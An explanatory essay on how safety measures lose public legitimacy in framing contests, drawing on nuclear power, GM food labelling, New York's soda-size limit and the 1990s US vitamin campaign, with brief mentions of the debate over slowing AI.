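# How Safety Interventions Lose Legitimacy in Public Framing Contests

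## Frames, legitimacy and precaution

Governments, scientists, companies and campaigners sometimes try to reduce the harm from a product or technology by restricting it, slowing it down or warning people about it. These safety interventions include speed limits, labels on cigarette packets, moratoriums on one type of experiment and a company's decision not to release a new system. Opponents usually dispute how people should see a measure as well as whether it works. A measure that people come to see as meddling or scaremongering can fail even where the danger is real. Most of the research on these disputes concerns nuclear power, food, drugs and the climate, and the dispute over slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent.

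Supporters of compulsory AIDS testing can describe it as a way to find infections before they spread, while opponents can describe the same rule as the state forcing a medical test on people who have done nothing wrong. The political scientists Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock reported in 1991 that most people backed mandatory testing when a survey question stressed public health, but most sided with the rights of people with AIDS when it stressed civil liberties.

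### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations count for more than others. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A speaker who does this fully defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy.

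Both descriptions of the AIDS rule fit the scheme. For a health official, the problem is undetected infection, the cause is that carriers do not know their status, the moral point is a duty not to endanger others, and the remedy is the test. For a civil libertarian, the problem is coercion, the cause is frightened officials, the moral point is a right to privacy, and the remedy is voluntary testing. Few speakers spell out all four. Entman noted that a single sentence may perform several of these functions and that many sentences perform none.

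What a speaker leaves out matters too. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Entman observed, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians argued over those two, and hardly anyone in the coverage raised negotiation, so the idea won few supporters and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Debates about safety interventions can likewise narrow to a choice between a ban and no rule, leaving out temporary or partial restrictions.

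In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that people work out what is going on around them by using frames, shared schemes of interpretation that they rarely notice. Two men grappling on the ground may be fighting, wrestling for sport or rehearsing a play, and a bystander has to decide which before the scene makes sense. Goffman took the term from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had asked how animals at play know that a nip is not a bite.

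Matthew Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, argues that all information comes in some frame and that a speaker can choose one while staying faithful to the facts, so he rejects the common use of "framing" to mean spin. He also separates a frame from a position. American conservatives long opposed climate policy by talking about its economic cost, and environmental advocates later used the same economic frame to talk about green jobs. People answering a hostile frame may therefore be able to use it for their own side, even if their opponents introduced it.

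### Nuclear power as a framing contest

A framing contest is a dispute in which opposing sides try to make their own description of an issue the accepted one. The best-known study of one is *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They examined American television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns spanning four decades, and sorted what they found into "packages", each made up of a central idea and the metaphors, slogans and images that evoke it.

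Gamson and Modigliani found that supporters of nuclear power had two main packages. "Progress" tied reactors to society's commitment to technology and economic growth, and "energy independence" presented them as a way to free the country from foreign oil. Critics had four. Under "soft paths", nuclear power belonged to a wasteful, centralised way of life, and the country should turn to conservation and small-scale sources. Under "public accountability", the companies that profited from reactors had escaped public control. Under "not cost effective", reactors were a poor investment. Under "runaway", people had unleashed a force they could not control and would have to live with the results. An ambivalent package, "devil's bargain", was for those who thought the benefits and the dangers were both real.

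For about two decades after 1945, the progress frame had little competition in the American nuclear debate. *‘We Are All Harrisburg’* (Del Pero 2015), a history of that debate, shows how widely the frame appealed. Cold War officials promised power "too cheap to meter", Disney produced a children's book about "our friend, the atom", and in 1962 the radicals of Students for a Democratic Society looked forward to small communities running on nuclear energy. Some groups objected, including three industrial unions that began a legal fight in 1956 to stop the Fermi reactor outside Detroit and lost at the Supreme Court in 1961 (Southern 2014, *Changing Nature*).

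The same reactor partially melted down in 1966. Gamson and Modigliani found that the accident drew very little coverage and almost no public argument. By Del Pero's count, American utilities committed to buying 68 nuclear units between 1966 and 1968, compared with 22 from 1955 to 1965.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody, and an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers nearby in the following six years (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Yet *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, public accountability and runaway technology became the main frames for the story, and the press looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened both frames, which held until about 2001, when the trend began to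 turn under the Bush administration.

Three Mile Island brought days of public confusion and an official warning to some residents to leave, while Fermi brought neither. But much had also changed in the thirteen years between the accidents. Del Pero lists a new ecological awareness, a collapse of faith in experts and politicians, utilities that had oversold their product, and a wave of environmental law that gave citizens a way to challenge each plant. By 1979, unlike in 1966, reporters had critical interpretations to draw on and organised groups ready to supply more.

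Support for nuclear power was already falling before the Three Mile Island accident. In Harris polls cited in *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published by Resources, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one some years earlier and by two to one in October 1978. Support fell more sharply after the accident. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about 60% favored building plants and 30% opposed it beforehand, compared with about 45% on each side straight afterwards, with a brief rebound in support some months later.

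One explanation is the amount of news coverage. The sociologist Alan Mazur wrote, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that public opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. Gamson and Modigliani were more cautious. They treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems in which people make meaning, and declined to call either the cause of the other. People use what they find in the news but combine it with their own experience and what friends tell them. Gamson and Modigliani's reading seems safer, because the polls alone cannot separate the effect of the coverage from that of the accident that prompted it.

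A frame's success depends on more than the quality of its story. *Framing Nuclearity* (Mažeikienė, Kasperiūnienė and Tandzegolskienė, 2021) summarises the three factors that, for Gamson and Modigliani, shape how well a package does: how well it resonates with wider cultural themes, how actively its sponsors promote it, and how well it suits journalists' working habits. Political opportunities also matter. The same events, including Chernobyl, led to strong anti-nuclear movements in some Western European countries and weak ones in others, depending heavily on whether a movement had a real chance of blocking construction.

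AI is now the subject of a similar contest. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with interviews with 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It identifies three debates: how developers make AI, what kind of thing an AI system is, and how people ought to use it. The central dispute in the third debate was whether to slow development down or speed it up.

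### Legitimacy, trust and popularity

Unlike the other anti-nuclear packages, public accountability is a complaint about the people in charge, and it would stand even if a reactor were perfectly safe. Disputes over safety interventions repeatedly shift in this way, from whether something is dangerous to who has the right to decide.

Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide a matter, held even by people who dislike the decision. Trust is the expectation that a body is competent and honest and will act in one's interest. Popularity is whether people like a measure. Legitimacy can exist without the other two. A driver may hate a speeding fine and think the police incompetent, but still accept that the state has the right to set speed limits. Conversely, a patient may trust her doctor completely but be outraged if he tries to forbid her to drink.

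The distinction matters in practice because a legitimate body can keep unpopular rules in place for a long time, while one without legitimacy has to persuade people to accept each rule it makes.

The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), divided legitimacy into three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. An aviation regulator has it because passengers want to fly safely and airlines sell more tickets when passengers feel safe. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that an organisation and its conduct are right, whoever benefits. A drug regulator earns it by publishing its evidence and barring reviewers from owning shares in the firms they review. An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when it makes sense to people, to the point where they take it for granted. Few travellers ask why an aircraft needs a certificate before it flies. A new agency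 for a new technology lacks cognitive legitimacy, so it has to explain why it exists before it can explain its rules.

The United States Atomic Energy Commission lost moral legitimacy while keeping its cognitive legitimacy. Its cognitive legitimacy held because Americans took for granted that some federal body should oversee reactors. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it, so critics could fairly say that it favored the industry it regulated. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Del Pero notes that opponents of nuclear power still called the new body timid, while the industry resented its controls.

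### Precaution and its two errors

Precaution means acting against a possible harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. In the best-known official version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Anyone who decides under uncertainty can make the mistake of restricting something safe or allowing something harmful. A stricter standard allows fewer harmful things but restricts more safe ones, and a looser standard does the opposite, so reducing both mistakes requires better evidence.

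Suppose an official must decide whether to restrict a product that has a probability *p* of being harmful. Allowing a harmful product causes society a loss of *H*, and restricting a safe one causes a loss of *B*, the benefits people go without. To minimize expected loss, the official should restrict the product when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *H* is ten times *B*, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. On average, ten out of eleven products restricted right at that threshold will be safe, even though the official judged each case correctly.

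In practice, officials rarely know any of these numbers, which leaves room for framing. Opponents can argue that *p* is tiny, that *B* is enormous, or that the restriction won't prevent *H* because somebody else will sell the product anyway. They can also question the official's authority to make the calculation, without disputing the numbers.

Whether the response to Three Mile Island restricted something safe is still open to argument. The British journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought it clearly did. He said the fail-safe system had worked, the accident had caused a scare but no disaster, and scare coverage had nearly paralysed the industry. That account is too simple, because Del Pero's history shows that before the accident costs had been climbing for years, utilities had overestimated demand, and lawsuits were already delaying plants.

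### Hirschman's three arguments and the five charges

Many objections to safety interventions follow patterns much older than the technologies involved. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman reviewed two centuries of argument against civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state, and found that opponents kept making the same three claims.

The perversity argument is that a reform will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. Critics of strict reactor rules, for example, argue that the rules drive utilities back to coal, whose smoke kills more people. The futility argument is that the reform will change nothing. When New York City tried to limit the size of soft drinks, critics pointed out that a customer could buy two. The jeopardy argument is that the reform will endanger something valuable society already has, such as personal liberty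 or a technical lead.

Hirschman accepted that these arguments are sometimes right, since reforms do sometimes backfire. But he objected that people make them almost by reflex, whatever the reform or the evidence, and he thought this alone was a reason to ask for proof. He saw a similar reflex in reformers, who claim that disaster will follow unless everyone acts at once. Campaigners for safety interventions rely heavily on this claim.

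An opponent can make any of Hirschman's three arguments while granting that the reformer means well and that the problem exists. Of the five charges that safety interventions commonly face, the false-alarm charge denies the problem and the motive charge denies the good intentions. The other three are closer to Hirschman's patterns. The cost-of-delay charge is often a perversity argument, the paternalism charge is a jeopardy argument about liberty, and the rivalry charge combines futility and jeopardy. In practice opponents combine the charges, and a charge can damage more than one kind of legitimacy, so the table gives the main target of each.

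| Charge | What opponents claim | Legitimacy it mainly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | The measure takes away choices that belong to individuals | Moral: the body has no right to decide this for adults |
| Cost of delay | The measure harms people by keeping benefits from them | Pragmatic: the public loses by it |
| False alarm | The danger is imaginary or exaggerated | Cognitive: without a danger, the measure makes no sense |
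| Rivalry | Restraint hands the advantage to a competing firm, region or country | Pragmatic: we pay and a competitor gains |
| Motive | Supporters really seek money, market protection or power | Moral: the stated purpose is a pretence |

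## What experiments and campaigns show about competing frames

Opponents who make one of these five charges are usually asking people to judge a measure on different grounds. Researchers often describe how this works with a formula adapted from the psychology of attitudes, the expectancy-value model. It treats a person's attitude to a measure as a sum over the considerations that bear on it. Each consideration has a value, *v*, for how good or bad the measure looks on that count, and a weight, *w*, for how much that count matters to the person:

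attitude = (*v*₁ × *w*₁) + (*v*₂ × *w*₂) + (*v*₃ × *w*₃) + …

The weights add up to one, so extra weight on one consideration has to come from the others.

Suppose a city plans to require helmets on electric scooters. One voter thinks the rule is very good for safety (+0.8), bad for liberty (−0.6) and somewhat bad on cost (−0.4). Safety matters most to her, so she starts out mildly in favour. Opponents then campaign for several weeks, arguing that adults can decide for themselves, and liberty comes to matter more to her than safety.

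| Consideration | Value | Weight before | Value × weight | Weight after | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.8 | 0.6 | +0.48 | 0.3 | +0.24 |
| Liberty | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Cost | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Attitude | | | **+0.28** | | **−0.14** |

She now opposes the rule, although she still believes that helmets prevent just as many injuries. Because the values for safety and liberty are 1.4 apart, every 0.1 of weight that moves from safety to liberty lowers her attitude by 0.14, and a shift of 0.2 is enough to bring it to zero.

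The city can try to restore the weight she gives safety by talking about injuries again, or it can change the rule. If it exempts private land and slow scooters, and she then rates the rule at only −0.1 for liberty, her attitude rises to +0.11 even with liberty as her main concern. An opponent who claims that helmets hardly work is trying to lower her +0.8 rating for safety rather than shift her weights, as the liberty campaign did.

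Some evidence suggests that frames change how much weight people give to competing values. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report focused on free speech and the other on the risk of disorder. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan rally, and the two groups differed in how important they thought free speech and public order were. In a second experiment, the researchers also timed how quickly students recognised words connected with each idea, and found no sign that the frame had brought one idea to mind faster.

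Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus doubt that emphasis has so large an effect. Their working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, points out that most frames in experiments also give people new information. When they separated the two, the information changed opinions and the emphasis alone had very little effect. If they are right, the voter in the example probably learned something from the campaign, perhaps that the fine is large or that the rule covers short trips in a park. The city would then be wrong to reply as if the wording had tricked her.

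### Strong frames, weak frames and repetition

The 1991 survey on AIDS testing, like most early framing research, gave each person only one side of the argument. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) gave people both sides at once and found that they mostly went back to the position that suited their values. On that evidence, framing is a worry mainly when people hear only one side.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested a wider range of contests. They ran two experiments with adults and college students, one about a plan to manage urban growth and the other about an extremist group that wanted to hold a rally. To measure frame strength, they first had other people rate how persuasive various arguments were. For the growth plan, the strong frame in favour was protecting open space, and the strong frame against was the economic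 cost, including higher housing prices. The weak frame in favour was that compact neighbourhoods build community, and the weak frame against was that such rules are too complicated for ordinary voters to decide on.

Chong and Druckman then divided participants into more than a dozen groups, which read different combinations of zero to three frames before rating the plan on a seven-point scale. A single strong frame moved opinion. Weak frames did little, even when participants read one twice. When participants read two opposing strong frames, the effects tended to cancel out, leaving opinion close to the control group's. In some contests between a strong and a weak frame, people who read both moved further towards the strong frame than people who had read the strong frame alone.

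Chong and Druckman call this last result a contrast effect. The most likely explanation is that readers who see a poor argument next to a good one conclude that the side making the poor one has nothing better. Defenders of a safety rule therefore have reason to drop their less convincing warnings. A campaigner with good evidence that a pesticide harms farm workers may lose support by adding a weak claim that it also harms shoppers.

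This is partly circular, because a strong frame is by definition one that people find persuasive. But different people rated the frames beforehand, so the ratings were a real prediction. The experiments don't establish why people find some frames persuasive, and Chong and Druckman warn against assuming that strong frames are better arguments. A frame can be strong because it uses a familiar symbol or provokes fear, so a regulator with better evidence may still have the weaker frame.

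Party loyalty can also override frame strength. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Erik Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration. People followed the stronger argument when told that the parties were only moderately divided. When told that the parties were far apart, they followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and felt more sure of their opinion afterwards. Good arguments may therefore do very little for a safety measure that becomes a party issue.

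### When the counterframe arrives

A counterframe opposes a frame the audience has already encountered. In most public disputes, people encounter the frames weeks or months apart, which the 2007 design could not capture.

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on competing frames. One set the danger of terrorism against the loss of civil liberties under the Patriot Act, the American law that widened the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. People who read both sides in one sitting ended up near the middle, but those who read them days or weeks apart mostly sided with whichever they had read last, because the effect of the first had faded.

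Chong and Druckman asked part of the sample to say, as they read each statement, whether it made them more or less favourable to the law, and asked others to judge only the style of the writing. Those who judged the law as they read held much more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message than the later one.

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports a field experiment from the opening months of a 2006 campaign for governor. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw controlled about $2 million of the incumbent's television and radio advertising. They randomly assigned when the television advertising would start in each media market and how much of it would run, and they interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. They found that the television advertising had strong effects on voting preferences, but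 the effects soon disappeared.

In *Counter-Framing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman followed people over time and varied when a counterframe came and how often it was repeated. They found that the best strategy depends on the audience. People who were motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first frame tended to defend them against the counterframe, while people with weaker opinions were much easier to persuade.

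Casual early support does little for a safety campaign. If a poll finds 70% in favour of a rule few people have thought about, a month of advertising can undo that support. Speaking first helps if it gives people a reason to make up their minds. Opponents of a rule can often wait without hurting their chances, particularly when the date of the vote is fixed.

### Who is speaking

A frame's effect can depend on who delivers it. *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) reports two laboratory experiments. In one, students read an argument about government help for the poor, framed as a humanitarian matter or as a matter of public spending. Some read that it came from Colin Powell, the retired general, and others that it came from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. In the other, they read an article about a Klan rally that appeared to come from either the *New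 York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The frames changed opinion when the source was credible but had no detectable effect when it wasn't.

Druckman presents this as reassuring, since politicians and the press cannot sway people with whatever frame they like. It also explains why opponents of a safety measure spend so much effort attacking its supporters' character. If they can persuade the audience that a health agency is corrupt or incompetent, the agency's frame stops working, and they don't need a better one.

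A source's credibility also depends on the audience. *Who said what?* reports two survey experiments in which a frame worked when the source and the listener shared an ideology and failed when they did not. This held for people on the left and the right, whatever the frame was about. Committed ideologues were as ready to oppose a Klan rally for the sake of public safety as to support it for the sake of free speech, provided the argument came from their own side.

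These studies used real people, newspapers or political labels, so it's hard to be sure that credibility was the cause. Someone who trusts the *New York Times* may also share its politics. *When do sources persuade?* avoids this problem by using an invented news outlet, described to some participants as reliable and to others as unreliable. The descriptions changed how much participants trusted the outlet, and the difference was still there up to ten days later. But the better reputation made the outlet somewhat more persuasive on the more partisan topics and no more persuasive on a less political one. So a good reputation probably helps a frame, though by less than the comparison of Powell and Springer suggests.

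### How large the effects are

In *Real, but Limited* (2022), Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled the results of 138 political framing experiments. They found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes, small effects when people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour.

A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. If opinions follow a bell curve, a medium effect means that the average person who has seen the frame leans further in its direction than about 69% of those who haven't. For a small effect the figure is about 58%, and for no effect it is 50%. Contests over safety measures nearly always involve competing frames, so the small effect is the better estimate for them.

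Even that estimate may be too high, since journals prefer to publish experiments that find an effect, and participants read messages they would skip at home. But experiments can also underestimate a frame's effect, because participants have already met the frame in the news. If months of coverage have framed a rally as a matter of free speech, one more free speech article in a laboratory may change nobody's mind. The researcher will then wrongly conclude that the frame has no effect, when it had already influenced participants before the experiment began. Researchers call this pretreatment, and it affects experiments on every familiar topic, which now includes AI risk.

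The weak result for behaviour may not apply to ballot measures. Going to a meeting or giving money takes effort, and a slightly warmer attitude is seldom enough to make people do either. A voter already has the ballot in front of her, so a small change of attitude can change her vote with no extra effort.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider research on how wording affects thought. They conclude that framing is powerful but its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. The experiments are also limited as evidence about legitimacy, because most measure whether people like a policy and few measure whether people think the body behind it has the right to make it.

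### California's vote on labelling genetically modified food

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, a citizens' initiative that would have required labels on many foods made from genetically modified plants or animals and stopped companies from advertising such foods as "natural". It was a mild safety intervention because it banned no food. Its supporters mainly argued that people have a right to know what they are eating, and said little about proven harm.

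In September, a poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. Opponents began their main television campaign around the start of October. In the second half of that month, the same pollsters found 44% in favour and 42% against. Separate online polls by Pepperdine University and the California Business Roundtable showed support falling from about 67% in late September to 48% in the second week of October and 39% at the end of the month. On election day, 48.6% voted for the measure and 51.4% against.

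Opponents spent about $46 million and supporters about $9 million. Monsanto, which sold genetically modified seed, made the largest contribution to the No campaign, more than $8 million, and other seed, pesticide and food companies gave most of the rest. Organic food businesses and consumer groups provided much of the supporters' money.

The No campaign attacked the measure and spent little of its money defending genetically modified food. Its advertisements warned that the law would raise a family's grocery bill by as much as $400 a year, a figure from a study the campaign had paid for. They said a trial lawyer had written the text and that it invited lawsuits against farmers and grocers. They also mocked the exemptions, under which soy milk might need a label while milk from cows that ate genetically modified feed would not. Voters could accept all of this and still want to know what was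 in their food. In the formula's terms, the campaign mostly did not dispute the value of information but gave people other things to weigh against it.

The campaign also chose its spokespeople carefully. An early advertisement featured Henry Miller, a former Food and Drug Administration official, and identified him with Stanford University. The campaign changed the advertisement after Stanford objected that Miller worked at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute on its campus, and that the university took no position on the measure.

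The polls are consistent with $46 million of counterframing having shifted opinion, but they may not measure its effect. The timing fits, and the campaign resembled the experiments, with casual early support, a strong counterframe arriving late, and a final result close to the even split that two strong frames tend to produce. The advertising also started at about the time counties were sending out postal ballots, which roughly half of California's voters used.

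But California had no control group. Support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches, even without an expensive campaign, because people who develop doubts tend to vote for the status quo. Most of the state's large newspapers urged a No vote, and in October the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science issued a statement against mandatory labels. Some voters probably read the measure and disliked its exemptions without any help from an advertisement. The polls cannot separate these causes, and they were also imprecise. Excluding undecided voters, the Pepperdine poll at the end of October put support at about 44%, nearly five points below the result.

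Votes on similar measures in other states give a rough comparison. In Washington in 2013, support fell from 66% in a September poll to 46% in October, and the measure lost with 49% of the vote after opponents had heavily outspent supporters. In Oregon in 2014, opponents again spent more, but supporters had several million dollars to reply with, and the measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. In Colorado that same year, supporters had around $1 million against some $16 million and got only about 35% of the vote. Sides that cannot afford to reply seem to lose badly, but this is based on only four elections in states with different politics, and donors may have held back in Colorado because they expected to lose.

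Thomas Stratmann (2006) offers better evidence on campaign spending in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* He compared parts of California that saw different amounts of advertising about the same ballot measures between 2000 and 2004. The text of each measure and the statewide news were the same in every area, so they can't by themselves explain why areas voted differently. Advertising changed votes, and spending in favour of a measure worked at least as well as spending against it.

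It is therefore reasonable to think that the No campaign changed some votes on Proposition 37. The measure lost by about 350,000 votes out of 12.5 million, so it would have passed if 1.5% of voters had switched from No to Yes. An effect that an experimenter would call small could have decided the result, and so could the newspaper editorials.

In a *New York Times* poll in January 2013, two months after voters rejected the labelling measure, 93% of Americans said that foods with genetically modified ingredients should carry a label. Later that year, *Public Perceptions of Labeling Genetically Modified Foods*, by William Hallman, Cara Cuite and Xenia Morin of Rutgers University, reported that 73% agreed when asked directly that labels should be compulsory. But when respondents were first asked an open question about what information they would like to see on food labels that wasn't already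 there, only 7% mentioned genetic modification.

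## The charge of paternalism

California's labelling measure would have kept all foods on sale and let shoppers choose among them. Rules that remove a product or make it harder to get draw a more personal objection, that they are paternalistic. Critics often use the phrase "nanny state", which Iain Macleod, a British politician and former health minister, coined in 1965.

According to the Centre for Health and the Public Interest, a British think tank, critics who call a measure paternalistic claim both that it limits people's freedom and that it does so for their own good. Quarantine limits freedom far more than a tax on lemonade does, yet it rarely attracts the charge because it protects other people. Health officials tend to respond with the number of lives a measure would save, but this doesn't answer the charge, because a critic can accept that number and still object to limiting people's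 freedom for their own good.

### How protection comes to look like intrusion

A man who drinks a litre of cola a day bears most of the harm himself. Nobody else has an obvious complaint, so an official who steps in seems to be correcting him.

Cola is also familiar to people who have drunk it since childhood, and any harm it does develops slowly and looks like ordinary ill health. People expect someone to check a reactor or a new medicine before it is used. With cola, the restriction is new, so people ask the regulator rather than the manufacturer for a justification.

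How often people run into the rule also matters. When New York City banned trans fats in restaurants, cooks changed their oil and few diners noticed. A limit on cup sizes does less to restrict what people consume, but customers would run into it every time they ordered a drink.

Losing a choice can make it more attractive. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. In the early 1970s Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. In *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (1973), Michael Mazis, Robert Settle and Dennis Leslie compared Miami shoppers with shoppers in Tampa, which had no ban, and found that the Miami shoppers rated phosphate detergents as more effective. The cities may have differed in other ways, but it's hard to see why the detergents would have cleaned better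 in Miami.

Chau, Kite and colleagues (2019), in *Talking about a nanny nation*, collected 81 Australian newspaper articles that used "nanny state" in the headline or opening paragraphs. Journalists and columnists accounted for 63% of the uses and politicians for 19%. The targets included alcohol rules, speed limits, bicycle helmets and pool fences, and only nine of the uses could be read as defending the rules. Articles that lead with an insult are likely to be hostile, so the sample doesn't show how most coverage treats these rules.

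Chau and colleagues also cite a national survey in which 80% of Australians agreed that government sometimes needs laws to keep people from harming themselves, and 90% endorsed personal responsibility. Most people evidently hold both beliefs, so a campaign has plenty of room to change how much weight they give each.

### New York's limit on large soft drinks

In May 2012 Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, proposed to stop restaurants, cinemas, stadiums and street vendors from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 fluid ounces, a little under half a litre. Customers who wanted 32 ounces could still buy two cups. The rule exempted alcohol, fruit juice, diet drinks and drinks that were at least half milk, as well as supermarkets and convenience stores, which the state inspects.

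Within days the Center for Consumer Freedom, an industry-backed group, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* showing Bloomberg dressed as a nanny. Its slogan was "New Yorkers need a mayor, not a nanny" (Forer and Katrandjian, 2012, *Soft Drink Industry Fights Back, Depicting Bloomberg as Nanny*). The group also asked in the advertisement whether limits on pizza slices and hamburgers would come next.

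Bloomberg gave two defences of the limit that were hard to reconcile. He compared it to keeping people out of a building with asbestos in it, and he also called it "purely education", since anyone could still order a second cup. People in such a building haven't chosen to breathe asbestos, so the comparison didn't address the dispute over free choice. The education defence recognised that freedom, but it made the rule sound pointless.

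The Marist Poll's *Put Sugary Drink Ban on Ice…Ban Goes Too Far, Says Majority* (2012) came out the day after the advertisement, too soon for the advertisement to have created much of the opposition. In the poll, 53% of adults said the plan was government going too far, and 42% called it good health policy. Only 17% said they often bought drinks that large, so even if all of them opposed the plan, most opponents were people it would hardly have affected. These opponents seem to have objected on principle, or because they thought the plan wouldn't work, as 52% of respondents did.

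Later polls suggest that the nanny label never won majority support. A Quinnipiac University poll that QNS reported in *Poll* (2012) found in June that voters opposed the drinks limit by 51% to 46%, but split 43% to 43% on whether it made Bloomberg a "nanny mayor". By August, according to the News Tribune's *Poll*, opposition had reached 54%, yet voters rejected the description "nanny government" for the city's health measures by 48% to 38%. The two nanny questions were worded differently, so the shift may mean little. In April 2013, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *New York City Voters Back NYPD Monitor More Than 2-1* (2013) showed voters opposing the drinks limit by 56% to 39% but backing another Bloomberg proposal, to make shops hide their cigarettes, by 68% to 30%, which suggests that disliking one rule did not mean rejecting his health measures in general.

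### Who had the right to decide

The mayor appointed the members of the Board of Health, which would adopt the rule. When a coalition funded by soft-drink companies collected 60,000 signatures against the plan, a spokeswoman for the mayor replied that the board would decide "based on science, not political organizing", as Newsday's *60,000 sign petition against soda ban* reported. Her reply was fair to the petition's sponsors, but it also dismissed residents' objections. The board approved the rule in September, and trade and labour groups sued the following month.

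The rule never took effect because a trial judge struck it down in March 2013, just before its start date. He found that the board had exceeded its authority and that the exemptions made the rule arbitrary.

New York's highest court agreed on the question of authority in June 2014, by four votes to two. In *Matter of New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce*, Judge Pigott wrote for the majority that the board had made law, which only the elected City Council may do. An agency may weigh costs and benefits when it carries out a policy that legislators have chosen, but the board had no such policy to carry out and had decided for itself how to rank health, business profits and New Yorkers' freedom to choose what they drink. The council had already rejected proposals for warning labels and a tax on sugary drinks.

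This reasoning relied on the liberty argument. Pigott accepted that the board could ban lead paint or require window guards in high-rise flats where children live, because such rules barely interfere with anyone's autonomy and nearly everyone shares the values behind them. In his view, a rule about a daily pleasure that many people enjoy involves a disputed judgement about autonomy, and such judgements belong to elected bodies. On this reasoning, a measure needs a better mandate the more it intrudes on personal choice.

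The board had made large drinks inconvenient without banning them, but this moderation didn't help it either. The majority treated it as a further policy choice about how far a government may steer its citizens.

Judge Susan Read, dissenting, thought the majority had the history wrong. She argued that the board drew its power from the state legislature, and that the state had tried putting elected officials in charge of it in 1850, then returned it to appointed experts in 1866. In her view, New Yorkers had long ago decided that experts should make these decisions. Her legal argument is serious, but it would probably not have persuaded a public that mostly opposed the rule. Bloomberg would probably have done better to take the limit to the council, even though he might well have lost there.

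### The vitamin campaign of 1993 and 1994

Two decades earlier, the American supplement industry had used the liberty argument to take power away from a regulator permanently. In 1989 doctors recorded about 1,500 cases, 38 of them fatal, of a painful muscle and blood disorder associated with L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took for insomnia and depression. In 1990 Congress passed a law that would require sellers to have significant scientific agreement behind any health claim. In June 1993 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates foods and approves medicines, published rules applying that standard to supplements and said it was considering treating some amino acids and herbs as drugs or food additives.

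The industry presented these two proposals as a single threat. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Potent Politics of Vitamins* (1994), a brochure in health food shops told customers to "Write to Congress today or kiss your supplements goodby!" Some shops offered discounts to people who wrote, and on a national "blackout day" many refused to sell the products supposedly at risk. A television advertisement showed armed agents bursting into the actor Mel Gibson's house to seize his vitamins. A press release quoted by Holmes (1994) claimed that the FDA would require a prescription for chamomile tea. Senator Barbara Boxer of California received 35,000 letters about supplements in a year, nearly as many as about the economy.

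The FDA said that it had no plans to pursue any of the options it had listed and that people could buy anything safe. Its own task force had recommended as much freedom of choice as safety allowed. But because the list was public, opponents could treat its harshest option as the plan. A congressional aide who sympathised with the FDA told the Los Angeles Times that its officials had never understood the politics of the movement.

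The charge had some merit. Some products might well have left the shelves, and Congress had already had to restrain the FDA in 1976, after an earlier attempt to regulate what went into supplements. Other parts of the charge were false, and a senior figure at the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2021), the trade body for mainstream manufacturers, said at the time that campaigners had gone overboard. The campaign cleverly merged access to supplements with the rules on what sellers could claim about them, so people who feared losing their vitamins ended up pushing for looser rules on claims.

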